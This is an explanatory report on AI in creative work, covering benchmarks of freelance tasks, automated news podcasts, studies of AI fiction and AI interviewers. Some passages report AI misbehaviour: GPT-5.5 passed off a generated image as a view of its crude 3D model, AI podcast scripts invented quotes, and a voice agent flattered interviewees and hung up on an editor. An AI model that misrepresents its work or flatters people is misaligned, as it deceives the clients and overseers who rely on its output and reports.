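These estimates are too pessimistic in one respect, because a producer would often repair a flawed edit instead of starting again, but too optimistic in leaving out the damage serious mistakes can do. When experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated roughly 3 percent of its failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Most often, they considered its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

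GDPval's requests are also clearer than many real ones. When GDPval cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A podcast client who asks for an episode that is "a bit tighter" leaves even more for the editor to work out.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on complete commissions. It used 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, each with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects ranged from audio and video production to architecture and game development. Half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Three evaluators decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept each AI version as at least equal to the professional's.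 The index excludes projects that required teamwork or contact with the client, so it does not measure a large part of a producer's job.

Manus, the best system in the first results, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI deliverables and missing parts in 36 percent. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes in the brief, and some voice-overs sounded robotic.

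Several of AI's rare successes were in audio. AI systems matched or beat professionals at making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and combining voice-overs with intro and outro music. Podcast producers do the last of these for almost every episode. These results do not necessarily contradict the 2 percent for audio technicians in GDPval, because the two tests gave AI different tasks and tools. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists separate programs for generating speech, images and video among the tools in the freelance test.

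By July 2026 the top score had risen to 15.8 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that score for Anthropic's Fable 5, compared with 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. (An earlier figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5, which The Decoder reported, covered only 218 of the 240 projects.)

Some of the improvement came from a better set-up. The newer models worked on a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including the audio editor Audacity and the video editor Kdenlive. They had up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI system criticised each draft so that the model could revise it. The spending limit also rose, from $30 per project in the original test to $150 for Fable 5. Actual costs could be lower, but at that limit a client might save little compared with the $200 median price after paying someone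 to check the work.

The 15.8 percent figure is far below the 74 percent in GDPval partly because the two tests contain different work. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, while the freelance projects include much more design, video and 3D modelling. The lower figure is probably the better guide for video editors.

### Have newer models moved the line?

Newer models do better at visual work that depends on style, but there is still little evidence that their work is of professional quality. One freelance project was a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voice-over the client had recorded. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models produced smoother animation and matched it better to the sound, but judged that a client would not accept Fable 5's version as finished work. The published scores are not broken down by type of project,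 so it is unclear how much of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent came from audio and video.

The freelance results also complicate the distinction that the Otis interviewees drew between checkable tasks and tasks that need style. Logos and advertising images were among AI's early successes, although their quality is a matter of taste. AI systems also drew floor plans that did not match the client's sketch, an error that anyone could check. Checkable tasks are therefore not necessarily easy for AI, but failures in them are easier to catch, which is a good reason for a studio to hand over wire removal before the colour and mood of a scene.

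AI cannot yet take over checking the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models agreed overall with those of human evaluators. On newer models, its pass rates were much too high. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of an actual view of its crude 3D model, and someone had to open the model to discover this. A podcast producer faces a similar problem when polished show notes quote a sentence the guest never said.

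Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are well defined and relatively self-contained, so doing well on them would not mean that AI can automate a whole profession. In the podcast example, somebody has already chosen the guest and recorded the conversation before the editing task begins.

### An episode made entirely by software

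Software can also make an episode without a recorded conversation. In Google's research tool NotebookLM, a user uploads documents and gets back a discussion of them between two synthetic hosts. An automated podcast of this kind goes through four main steps:

1. Software extracts the text from the source documents.
2. An LLM selects the main points and puts them in order.
3. An LLM writes a script for the hosts, with questions, reactions and small hesitations.
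4. A text-to-speech model turns the script into two voices.

Errors can enter at every step. Text extraction may jumble a table or run a photo caption into the next paragraph. When the LLM selects the main points, it may keep a striking result and drop the sentence that limits it to a small group of patients.

Scriptwriting carries the greatest risk because the LLM has to produce words that are not in the source. If one host asks why a company closed its factory, for example, the other has to answer even if the article gives no reason. Listeners also can't hear quotation marks, so they may mistake a politician's claim for the host's own view, or a paraphrase for the politician's exact words.

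The voices then read out any mistake in the script in the same confident tone as the rest. They may also add errors, such as a mispronounced name or a sarcastic remark delivered sincerely. Most errors are therefore easiest to catch in the script, before anyone generates the audio. An editor can check a page of dialogue against the article much faster than they can listen to the episode and look up each claim.

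Small error rates add up over an episode. Suppose a script contains 40 factual statements and each has a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent, so about one episode in three would contain at least one error. A newspaper that produced thousands of such episodes would publish errors every day.

### The *Washington Post*'s personal podcasts

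In December 2025, the *Washington Post* introduced "Your Personal Podcast", an automated news podcast that used AI to customise episodes for each user (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*). Critics immediately questioned its accuracy. *The Washington Post Deployed Its Disastrous AI-Generated Podcasts* (Tangermann) reports that the faults included invented and misattributed quotes. Both are errors in the script rather than the synthetic voices.

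The newspaper knew about the problem before the launch. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) cited a summary of internal tests in which more than two-thirds of the scripts failed to meet the newspaper's standards. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reported failure rates of 68 to 84 percent over three rounds of testing.

The testers were told to fail a script if they were in doubt, so these rates overstate the share of scripts with definite errors. But even if half of the failures were false alarms, at least a third of the scripts would still have fallen short, which is more than an editor would be likely to accept from a reporter.

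The *Post* stood by the feature and pointed out that it was labeled "beta", meaning unfinished. Technology companies often release unfinished software and use customers' complaints to improve it. This approach suits a news podcast less well, because a listener who hears an invented quote has no reason to doubt it or complain.

Other companies were making similar products at the time. Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (2025) mentions Speechify's audio summaries and Google's use of AI podcast hosts to answer search queries.

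Personalisation also increases the amount of checking needed per listener. When a newsroom produces one daily episode, an editor can check the script once for the whole audience. If every subscriber gets a different script, each check may protect only one listener. A publisher could instead have editors approve a short segment on each story and use software only to select which segments each subscriber hears. The episodes would be less personalised, but an editor would have read everything in them.

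## Writing and storytelling

The *Washington Post*'s automated podcast scripts failed on accuracy, but an accurate script can still be dull. In blind tests, AI has written short passages that readers liked at least as much as a trained writer's. The claim that AI cannot tell stories therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as how it handles long stories, how varied its stories are, or reporting that no model has done. Researchers know a good deal about AI's sentences, its imitation of voices and its lack of variety, less about how it structures a long story, and very little about whether it can find original material.

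### Sentences

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports that 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones in a blind quiz in the *New York Times*. The margin is small, but even a tie would give publishers a reason to choose AI, because it costs almost nothing compared with paying a writer. The data visualisation site FlowingData (2026) pointed out that the passages were short and isolated, so the writing did not have to stay coherent for long.

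Readers also have trouble recognising AI's news writing. The journalism magazine CJR showed its readers five ledes, the opening lines of news stories, and asked whether each came from a news site or from ChatGPT. The average score across nearly 1,500 responses was just under 60 percent, compared with about 50 for guessing. Ledes are an easy case for AI because they are short and follow conventions found in thousands of published examples.

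### Voice

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran a harder test. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading US master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three LLMs from 2024 did the same with identical instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them. The writers never judged their own work.

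In the first round, the models had only the instructions. In the second, the researchers used **fine-tuning**, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. It worked as follows:

1. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, described what happened in each passage.
3. For each author, the researchers trained a separate version of GPT-4o to turn these descriptions back into the author's prose.
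4. Each version then wrote a new excerpt from a description of a passage that was not in its training data.

The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt over the human one, with the odds ratio in brackets.

| Readers | Judging | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Trained writers | Likeness to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
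| General public | Quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| General public | Likeness to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages because they compare the odds of choosing AI with the odds of choosing the person. If *p* is the share of choices that went to AI, then:

odds ratio = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))²

A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that AI won about 74 percent of the pairs, not that readers preferred it eight times as often. (The percentages for prompted AI come from applying this formula to the published ratios.)

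Fine-tuning changed the trained writers' verdict mainly by removing habits they disliked from the AI's prose. Detection software identified 97 percent of the prompted excerpts as AI-written, but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the higher the software rated an excerpt's likelihood of being AI-written, the less often trained writers chose it. Clichés explained about 16 percent of that effect, but almost none of it afterwards.

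The public had not minded these habits in the first place. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons judges gave. Lay judges tended to praise writing that flowed and was easy to follow, while trained writers looked at the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the purpose of an image or of a sentence's structure. But the lay judges barely agreed with one another about quality, so their average preference for AI hides very different tastes.

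The human excerpts came from imitators, so the result does not show that AI writes better than Atwood. A talented young novelist may be only mediocre at imitating other writers. Some evidence suggests that tuned models can also compete with the original authors. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* reports that creative writing students preferred AI imitations of authors such as Junot Díaz and Sigrid Nunez to the authors' own writing, or could not tell the difference. This is a podcast's summary of the research, so it carries less weight than the main experiment.

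The finding on prompted AI is probably out of date, since it is based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models may do better with trained readers even without fine-tuning. The finding on fine-tuned AI is less likely to reverse as models improve.

### What an imitation costs

Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated the cost of tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel:

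cost in dollars = 25 × *m* + 3

Here *m* is the size of the author's collected works in millions of tokens. Tokens are the chunks of text that LLMs process, usually a little shorter than a word. The cost ranged from $25 to $276 per author, with a median of $81. The trained writers in the experiment would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Within the range tested, imitations were no better for authors with more published text.

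The comparison exaggerates the saving because the $25,000 pays for a book, while the $81 pays only for raw text. Someone still has to plan the chapters, keep the plot consistent and revise the prose, and Chakrabarty and colleagues left that work out of their estimate. If it took an editor four months, most of the saving would disappear. A 400-word advertisement in a familiar style would need much less of this work.

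Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI excerpts. Many no longer trusted their ability to recognise good writing, and some came to see the value of writing in the process and the writer's intention. That may be a good reason to keep writing, but it will not persuade a client who cares only about the finished text.

### Structure

A 450-word excerpt has little room for a plot. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) studied longer stories, averaging about 4,750 words. They took 10,272 human stories from published books, had an LLM infer a writing prompt from each, and had five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write stories from the prompts. Another LLM then recorded 304 features of every story, such as whether it jumped around in time. On a sample of 240 judgements, the LLM agreed closely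 with people.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Emotion appears mainly as bodily sensation | 81% | 38% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

In the AI-written stories, a grieving character tends to reach acceptance, and the narrator then states the lesson. Frightened characters feel a tight chest and cold sweat. The human writers used more flashbacks and were more willing to leave an ending open.

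Polishing the sentences does not remove these differences. Russell and colleagues trained software to tell human from AI stories by their narrative features alone, and it scored 93.2 on a 100-point measure of accuracy. When an LLM rewrote the clichés and overwrought passages in 278 of the AI stories, the score on that set fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. A magazine that hired an editor to polish the sentences in AI drafts would therefore still get tidy, over-explained plots unless the editor reworked the plots too.

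Someone who commissions a safety video or a bedtime podcast may want a tidy plot with a single storyline and a clear lesson. The comparison may understate how complex AI's plots can be, since each model worked from a summary of a story that a person had already developed in full. Russell and colleagues measured how the stories differed but not which ones readers preferred.

There is much less evidence about novels. *POLARIS* (2026) used blind human ratings of long-form writing, but only to compare models with one another. Russell and colleagues report that detection software flagged nearly 20 percent of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI-generated. In March 2026, the publisher Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that software had flagged as about 78 percent AI-generated. Lionel Shriver wrote in *The Spectator* that the novel's author blamed a hired editor,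 and that the book had a respectable 3.5 stars on the review site Goodreads.

*Shy Girl* suggests that a novel containing a lot of AI text can get past a major publisher and satisfy some readers. It does not show that AI can write a novel alone, because nobody outside the project knows how much planning and revision people did. AI may therefore still be unable to sustain a good novel, but these studies have not established that.

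### Original material

In most of these experiments, researchers told the models what to write about. Chakrabarty and colleagues specified what should happen in each excerpt, and Russell and colleagues supplied a premise taken from an existing story written by a person. The results therefore show how well AI tells a story that someone else has found or invented.

In journalism, finding the story is a large part of the work. *Without journalists, there is no journalism* (Peña-Fernández, Meso-Ayerdi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed two decades of research on automation in the media. Before ChatGPT, automated news worked best for weather, finance and sport, where software could insert figures from a database into a template. LLMs can write without a template, but they still have to be given the facts. An LLM can write a clear report from the transcript of a council meeting, but it can't include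 an argument between two councillors in the corridor afterwards unless someone saw it and wrote it down.

AI agents can now search records and send emails, so a model might be able to uncover a story. But none of these experiments tested whether a model could find unpublished information. Until one does, reporting remains the strongest reason to doubt that AI could replace a whole journalist.

Invention is also more useful in fiction than elsewhere. An LLM can write a convincing account of a nurse's worst night shift, which may be all a short story needs, but in a documentary podcast that account would be a fabrication. None of the experiments tested narrative audio, where the writer also has to build the script around recordings of real people.

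### Variety across many stories

**Homogenisation** is the tendency of work made with AI to become more alike, even when each piece is good. In an early experiment by Doshi and Hauser, published in *Science Advances* in 2024, evaluators rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories were also more similar to each other. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, describes the same trade-off across several fields.

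Switching to another model may not add much variety. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 LLMs to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

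In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores exaggerate the problem, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the sameness.

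Neither study shows whether people would have been more varied than the models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5 percent of metaphors about time from 15 models mentioned a river, but people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. They tried to collect human answers but did not use the submissions because they suspected LLMs had written most of them.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares human stories of 200 to 300 words with stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, using 44 writing prompts from Reddit. For each story, an automated judge decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When one of the two came from the same model as the first story, the judge chose it 80 to 90 percent of the time for most models. When the first story was by a person and the choice was between another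 person's story and a model's, the judge chose the person's only 30.8 percent of the time.

The automated judge agreed with human annotators on 82 percent of 100 test comparisons, and the annotators agreed with each other on 86 percent. The stories were very short and written by amateurs, but *StoryScope* found a similar pattern in longer, published work. The human story was the most unusual of the six versions for 57.8 percent of its prompts, compared with 16.7 percent expected by chance.

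*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) analysed 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3 percent contained at least one of the same 11 words, which included character names, places and professions. A client who orders one story would not notice the repetition, but an editor who reads 200 submissions a month would, and a listener who hears a new AI story every night might.

### Why the stories are alike, and what helps

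Part of the cause seems to be post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave the openings of human stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, to one model at four stages of its training. They measured how unevenly each continuation moved between subjects, since human authors often dwell on one thing and then jump to another. On the *New Yorker* stories, the model's unevenness was 8 percent below the human level before post-training and 15 percent below after post-training's first step, and it fell further after that. The continuations also came to show less surprise and conflict and more neutral emotion.

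Professional literary fiction lost the most variation, because it started furthest from the model's default style. The study followed only one family of models, so other developers' training may have different effects. Still, the finding may explain why a chatbot that writes pleasant business emails can also write flat fiction.

Rewording the request makes models' writing a little more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most LLMs would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid and increasing the randomness of their output did little to make their stories more varied.

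Having a person plan the story seems to work better. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, divided the work into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and passed each story along a chain of contributors. In total, 333 people contributed to 427 stories. Non-expert judges rated stories from all-AI chains as more creative than those from all-human chains, but the all-AI stories were less varied.

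The researchers then put one person into an otherwise automated chain. A human planner made the stories more varied without lowering their creativity ratings, and the added variety remained after the later AI steps. Human revisers also added variety, but their stories received lower ratings. People who drafted or reviewed the stories made less difference. Each arrangement had fewer than 30 chains and the contributors were not professional writers, so the exact ranking of the roles is uncertain.

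The result suggests that a podcast producer would do better to decide what happens in an episode before asking AI for a script than to polish whatever the AI suggests. Working this way could still reduce the producer's paid hours. In the example episode, scripting takes four hours, while planning alone might take one.

### Does a distinctive voice protect a writer?

An unusual voice should help a writer stand out from ordinary chatbot writing, because every competitor has access to the same default style. It is likely to help much less against a model tuned to that writer's voice. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers preferred the tuned model's writing to the human imitations for 28 of the 30 authors, all known for their style.

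US copyright law does not protect style itself, although courts are still deciding whether developers may copy books to train models. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by 13 authors, the judge speculated that well-known authors with loyal readers would lose few sales to AI, while newcomers might never get noticed. Chakrabarty and colleagues think that established authors are also at risk, because cheap imitations can now reproduce what makes their writing distinctive. But the readers in their study judged anonymous excerpts, whereas someone buying the next Margaret Atwood novel may want it partly because Atwood wrote it.

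It is also unclear whether fine-tuning prevents homogenisation. Each tuned model in the experiment wrote only one excerpt for its author. Fifty stories from the same tuned model might be as alike as fifty from a chatbot, even if the prose were better. In *StoryScope*, stories kept their tidy structure after editing removed their clichés, which suggests that an author's plotting may be harder to copy than their sentences. But fine-tuning changes a model more deeply than editing changes a draft, so a test of tuned models on complete stories could give a different result.

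The argument for distinctive writers also assumes that readers want variety. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 ChatGPT conversations and found fiction in over a third of them. Some users repeatedly asked for variations on the same story over long periods. A small group of heavy users produced much of this fiction, so they may not resemble ordinary book buyers. But repetition is part of the appeal for these users, so an original novelist has little to offer them.

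Writers who are paid to sound like somebody else have the least protection. Suppose a podcast host has read 2,000 words of narration every week for ten years, all written by the same scriptwriter. At the prices in the experiment, the show's owner could tune a model on those scripts, about a million words, for roughly $40. The model might reproduce the host's voice well enough for routine episodes, but someone would still have to tell it what each episode is about, as the researchers did for every excerpt they tested.

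## Interviewing people

An interview show gets most of its material from the guest, so a model needs more than the host's voice to make one. AI interviewers can now ask prepared questions and follow up on the answers about as well as many trained people, provided the interviewee is willing and the conversation is private. There is no comparable evidence for interviews with people who lie or would rather not talk, and whether such people agree to an interview often depends on who is asking.

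### The steps of an interview

Suppose a reporter wants to know why a hospital closed its maternity ward. The work might go like this:

1. The reporter finds a former manager who knows the reasons and persuades her to talk.
2. The reporter prepares by reading the hospital's accounts and board minutes.
3. The reporter asks the planned questions.
4. The manager mentions that "we lost some people that winter", and the reporter realises that she means midwives who resigned.
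5. The reporter follows up by asking why they left.
6. The manager claims that nobody saw the closure coming, and the reporter challenges her with a letter in which the midwives warned the board.
7. The manager comes to trust the reporter and hands over her emails.

Preparation is the easiest step to share with AI, because nobody else has to cooperate. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, lists writing questions, running practice interviews and drafting messages to candidates among the things AI can do. A podcast host could likewise rehearse a difficult conversation with an LLM playing the guest. From the fourth step on, the reporter has to react to what the manager does, which is harder to plan for.

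### How an AI interviewer works

In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) built an interviewer from a single LLM and a few pages of written instructions. The instructions give the model a role (a professor who specialises in interviewing), a topic, an opening question and a limit of about 30 questions. They also include rules taken from sociology: let people raise subjects themselves, ask for particular events instead of generalities, try to understand how people see the world, and ask one thing at a time. GPT-4o, the model used in the study, had trouble following the rule about asking one thing at a time.

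After every answer, the program sends the model the instructions and the whole conversation so far, and the model writes the next question:

next question = LLM(*s*, *q*₁, *a*₁, …, *q*ₙ, *a*ₙ)

Here *s* stands for the instructions, and each *q* and *a* for an earlier question and its answer. Because the input includes these earlier exchanges, the model can generate a question about a remark from twenty minutes ago. But it can't generate one about the midwives' letter unless someone has put the letter into the instructions or given the model a way to find it.

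A voice interviewer usually adds speech recognition and a text-to-speech model. Each takes time to run, and long pauses after every answer make the conversation awkward. Converting speech to text also removes the speaker's tone and hesitation. Models that process sound directly could in principle use these cues.

Another LLM can then search the interview transcripts for themes. Geiecke and Jaravel had one read each transcript and mark whether the person mentioned a given subject. Its labels correlated with those of human readers 84 percent as strongly as different human readers' labels correlated with each other.

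### How good the questions are

Geiecke and Jaravel asked sociology PhD students to grade 20 of the AI's text interviews, on subjects from housing to climate change. A grade of 3 meant the AI did as well as an average human expert could have in a text chat with the same person, and a 5 meant it did as well as the best experts could have. The average grade was 2.95, and no interview received a 5.

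They then compared AI with four human interviewers, who were PhD students or recent graduates from the London School of Economics and Oxford. Eight sociology PhD students graded the transcripts without knowing which kind of interview each came from. They gave two grades, one relative to what experts could achieve in a text chat and one relative to what experts could achieve in person.

| Interview | Number of grades | Compared with experts in a text chat | Compared with experts in person |
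|---|---|---|---|
| Person, face to face | 15 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Person, text chat | 16 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 16 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 17 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

The AI with a voice did about as well as people who interviewed face to face. With so few grades, the small differences between those two rows could easily be due to chance. The graders read the interviews rather than hearing them, so a clumsy pause or a flat voice could not lower the AI's grades. That is reasonable for social research, where the transcript is the product, but podcast listeners also hear the interviewer.

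AI interviews also produce more material than questionnaires. In a study of what gives people's lives meaning, with 466 participants, those who talked to the AI wrote 142 percent more words than those who filled in text boxes. For *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, Chopra and Haaland (2023) ran 381 AI interviews about why people don't own stocks. Many interviewees believed that investing means actively picking good stocks, which takes knowledge they lacked. In a later summary, Chopra and Haaland report that the interviews predicted people's economic behaviour half a year afterwards.

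### The job interview experiment

The largest test comes from recruitment. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. Applications, 67,056 in all, were randomly assigned to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI used the recruiters' interview guide and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Recruiters then reviewed the interviews and the results of a written test, and made all the hiring decisions.

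| Share of all applicants who | Recruiter | AI | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people still in the job after a month. In a survey, 61 percent of the company's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality.

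The recruiters knew which applicants the AI had interviewed and may have judged them more generously. But generosity alone would probably have led to worse hires, and among people who accepted an offer, 60 percent of those interviewed by AI were still employed after a month, compared with 57 percent of the others.

Jabarian and Henkel's main explanation is that the AI collected more useful information. It covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. However, recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed to meet a requirement, while the AI ended only about 7 percent for that reason. Recruiters therefore no longer needed to cover some of the topics they missed. A reporter on deadline would also want to know when to end an interview.

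Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revision of *Voice AI in Firms*, add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. They argue that AI has an advantage when many people conduct the same interview, because differences between interviewers make the answers harder to compare. This is true of market research and opinion polling, but a talk show needs different questions for each guest to keep listeners interested. Applicants also asked the AI fewer questions than they asked recruiters, which may suit a company but would make a podcast conversation more one-sided.

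When applicants had a choice, 78 percent chose the AI interviewer. The set-up may have raised this figure because the AI called anyone who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* suggests that applicants may also have liked the AI's convenience or expected it to be fairer. Those who chose the AI had lower test scores on average. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes the choice as strategic, with applicants picking the interviewer they think will show them at their best. A politician with the same choice might pick the interviewer less likely to press for an answer.

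### What creative workers told an AI interviewer

Anthropic (2025) used its system, Anthropic Interviewer, to ask 1,250 professionals about AI at work. Claude drafted an interview plan, which researchers edited. Claude then interviewed participants by text for 10 to 15 minutes and helped analyse the transcripts. The participants included 125 creative workers, of whom 48 percent were writers and 21 percent visual artists.

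Of the creative workers, 97 percent said AI saved them time, and 68 percent said it improved their work. A web content writer had gone from 2,000 polished words a day to more than 5,000. A photographer had cut the time clients waited for edited pictures from 12 weeks to about three. But 70 percent mentioned trying to manage what their peers thought of their AI use, including a map artist who did not want the stigma of AI attached to the business.

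Several interviewees described work that had disappeared. A voice actor said that industrial voice acting, such as narration for company videos, had "essentially died". A creative director no longer hired a product photographer who had charged $2,000 a day, and acknowledged that the director's gain was another person's loss. These accounts show how AI can move income from one creative worker to another, but not how often this happens.

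All 125 interviewees said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many then described times when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". A musician hated to admit that a plugin had most of the control. An AI interviewer can therefore get people to admit mildly embarrassing things, at least when they expect to remain anonymous.

The percentages are less reliable than the individual accounts. Anthropic recruited participants through platforms that pay people for small online tasks, and the participants knew that an AI was asking them about AI. Of the professionals interviewed, 65 percent said AI mainly helped them with tasks rather than doing the tasks for them, but only 47 percent of tasks in Anthropic's usage data fitted that description. The interviewees may have differed from the users in that data, or they may have described their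 habits too favourably. The interviewer had no records to check their accounts against.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports a much larger round of interviews, held in December 2025 with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Among freelance creative workers, 23 percent said they had already benefited economically from AI, and 17 percent said it had already made their income or work less secure. In most other groups, benefits clearly outnumbered losses. Everyone interviewed had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, so the survey probably missed many people who had lost work and wanted nothing to do with AI.

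In these conversations, many people first said they wanted to be more productive. When the AI followed up by asking what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. This is the fifth step in the hospital example, and the AI did it with a simple question it could ask almost anyone. Noticing that "we lost some people" refers to midwives takes more knowledge of the particular story, and these studies did not test that separately.

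### Do people tell a machine more?

Some people say they find it easier to talk to AI. Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and those who preferred an AI interviewer often said this was because it did not judge them. In the job interview experiment, 3.3 percent of survey respondents who had talked to the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6 percent of those who had talked to a recruiter. Only 14 percent of invited applicants completed the survey.

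*I'm starting to think AI can do my job after all* (Kantrowitz, 2025) describes how Evan Ratliff, the reporter behind the podcast *Shell Game*, cloned his voice and had the clone interview the head of a technology company. Ratliff found that the man was "a little more forthcoming" with the clone than with him, and thought people might open up more when nobody seems to be there. But the interviewee worked in voice AI and was happy to play along, and one conversation can't show what other people would do.

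None of these studies measures whether people reveal more secrets to a machine than to a good human interviewer. The French voters explained a preference, and the study of life's meaning compared AI with text boxes. There is also evidence that AI puts some people off. In the job interview experiment, 5 percent of the applicants assigned to AI refused to continue with it, and another 7 percent of the interviews failed for technical reasons. In another recruitment trial, *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview completed it, even though a job was at stake. The trial did not offer the same interview with a person, so the length may have deterred applicants more than the AI did.

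The advantage of not feeling judged would also be smaller in public interviews. A voter talking to a research chatbot expects to be anonymous, while a podcast guest knows that thousands of listeners, including their employer and relatives, will judge the answers whoever asks the questions. If machines do encourage candour, reporters would probably benefit most in background interviews they don't plan to broadcast.

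### Journalists who sent an AI instead

In 2026, *Business Insider* reporter Amanda Hoover built a voice agent that sounded like her and had it phone four people about AI's role in journalism, according to the website Claw Times. The voice subscription cost $6 a month. The agent asked its prepared questions and kept the conversations going for several minutes, and one interviewee briefly wondered whether the real Hoover had taken over.

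The agent did badly when people stopped to think, filling every pause with another question or a compliment. An AI ethicist said the lack of space made her feel robotic herself. This may be hard to fix completely because a voice agent has to guess whether a silent speaker has finished. If it waits longer, it interrupts less but seems slow after every answer. A human interviewer can see that someone is about to continue, and may stay quiet on purpose because people often fill a silence with something they hadn't planned to reveal.

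The compliments also made the agent less believable. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, told Hoover that the agent's agreeableness "seemed more fake than the actual fake voice". Colman had a business interest in the subject, and AI Foundation's *I Built an Agent to Do My Job* (2026) notes that his company had advised Hoover on the experiment. But the agent flattered the other interviewees too. It could disagree, but had poor judgement about when to do so. When Hoover sent it to discuss the draft article with her editor, it argued with his suggestions and eventually hung up on him.

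Hoover had chosen all four people herself, and they had agreed to take part. Her trial and Ratliff's therefore skipped the first step, and neither agent faced a hostile interviewee.

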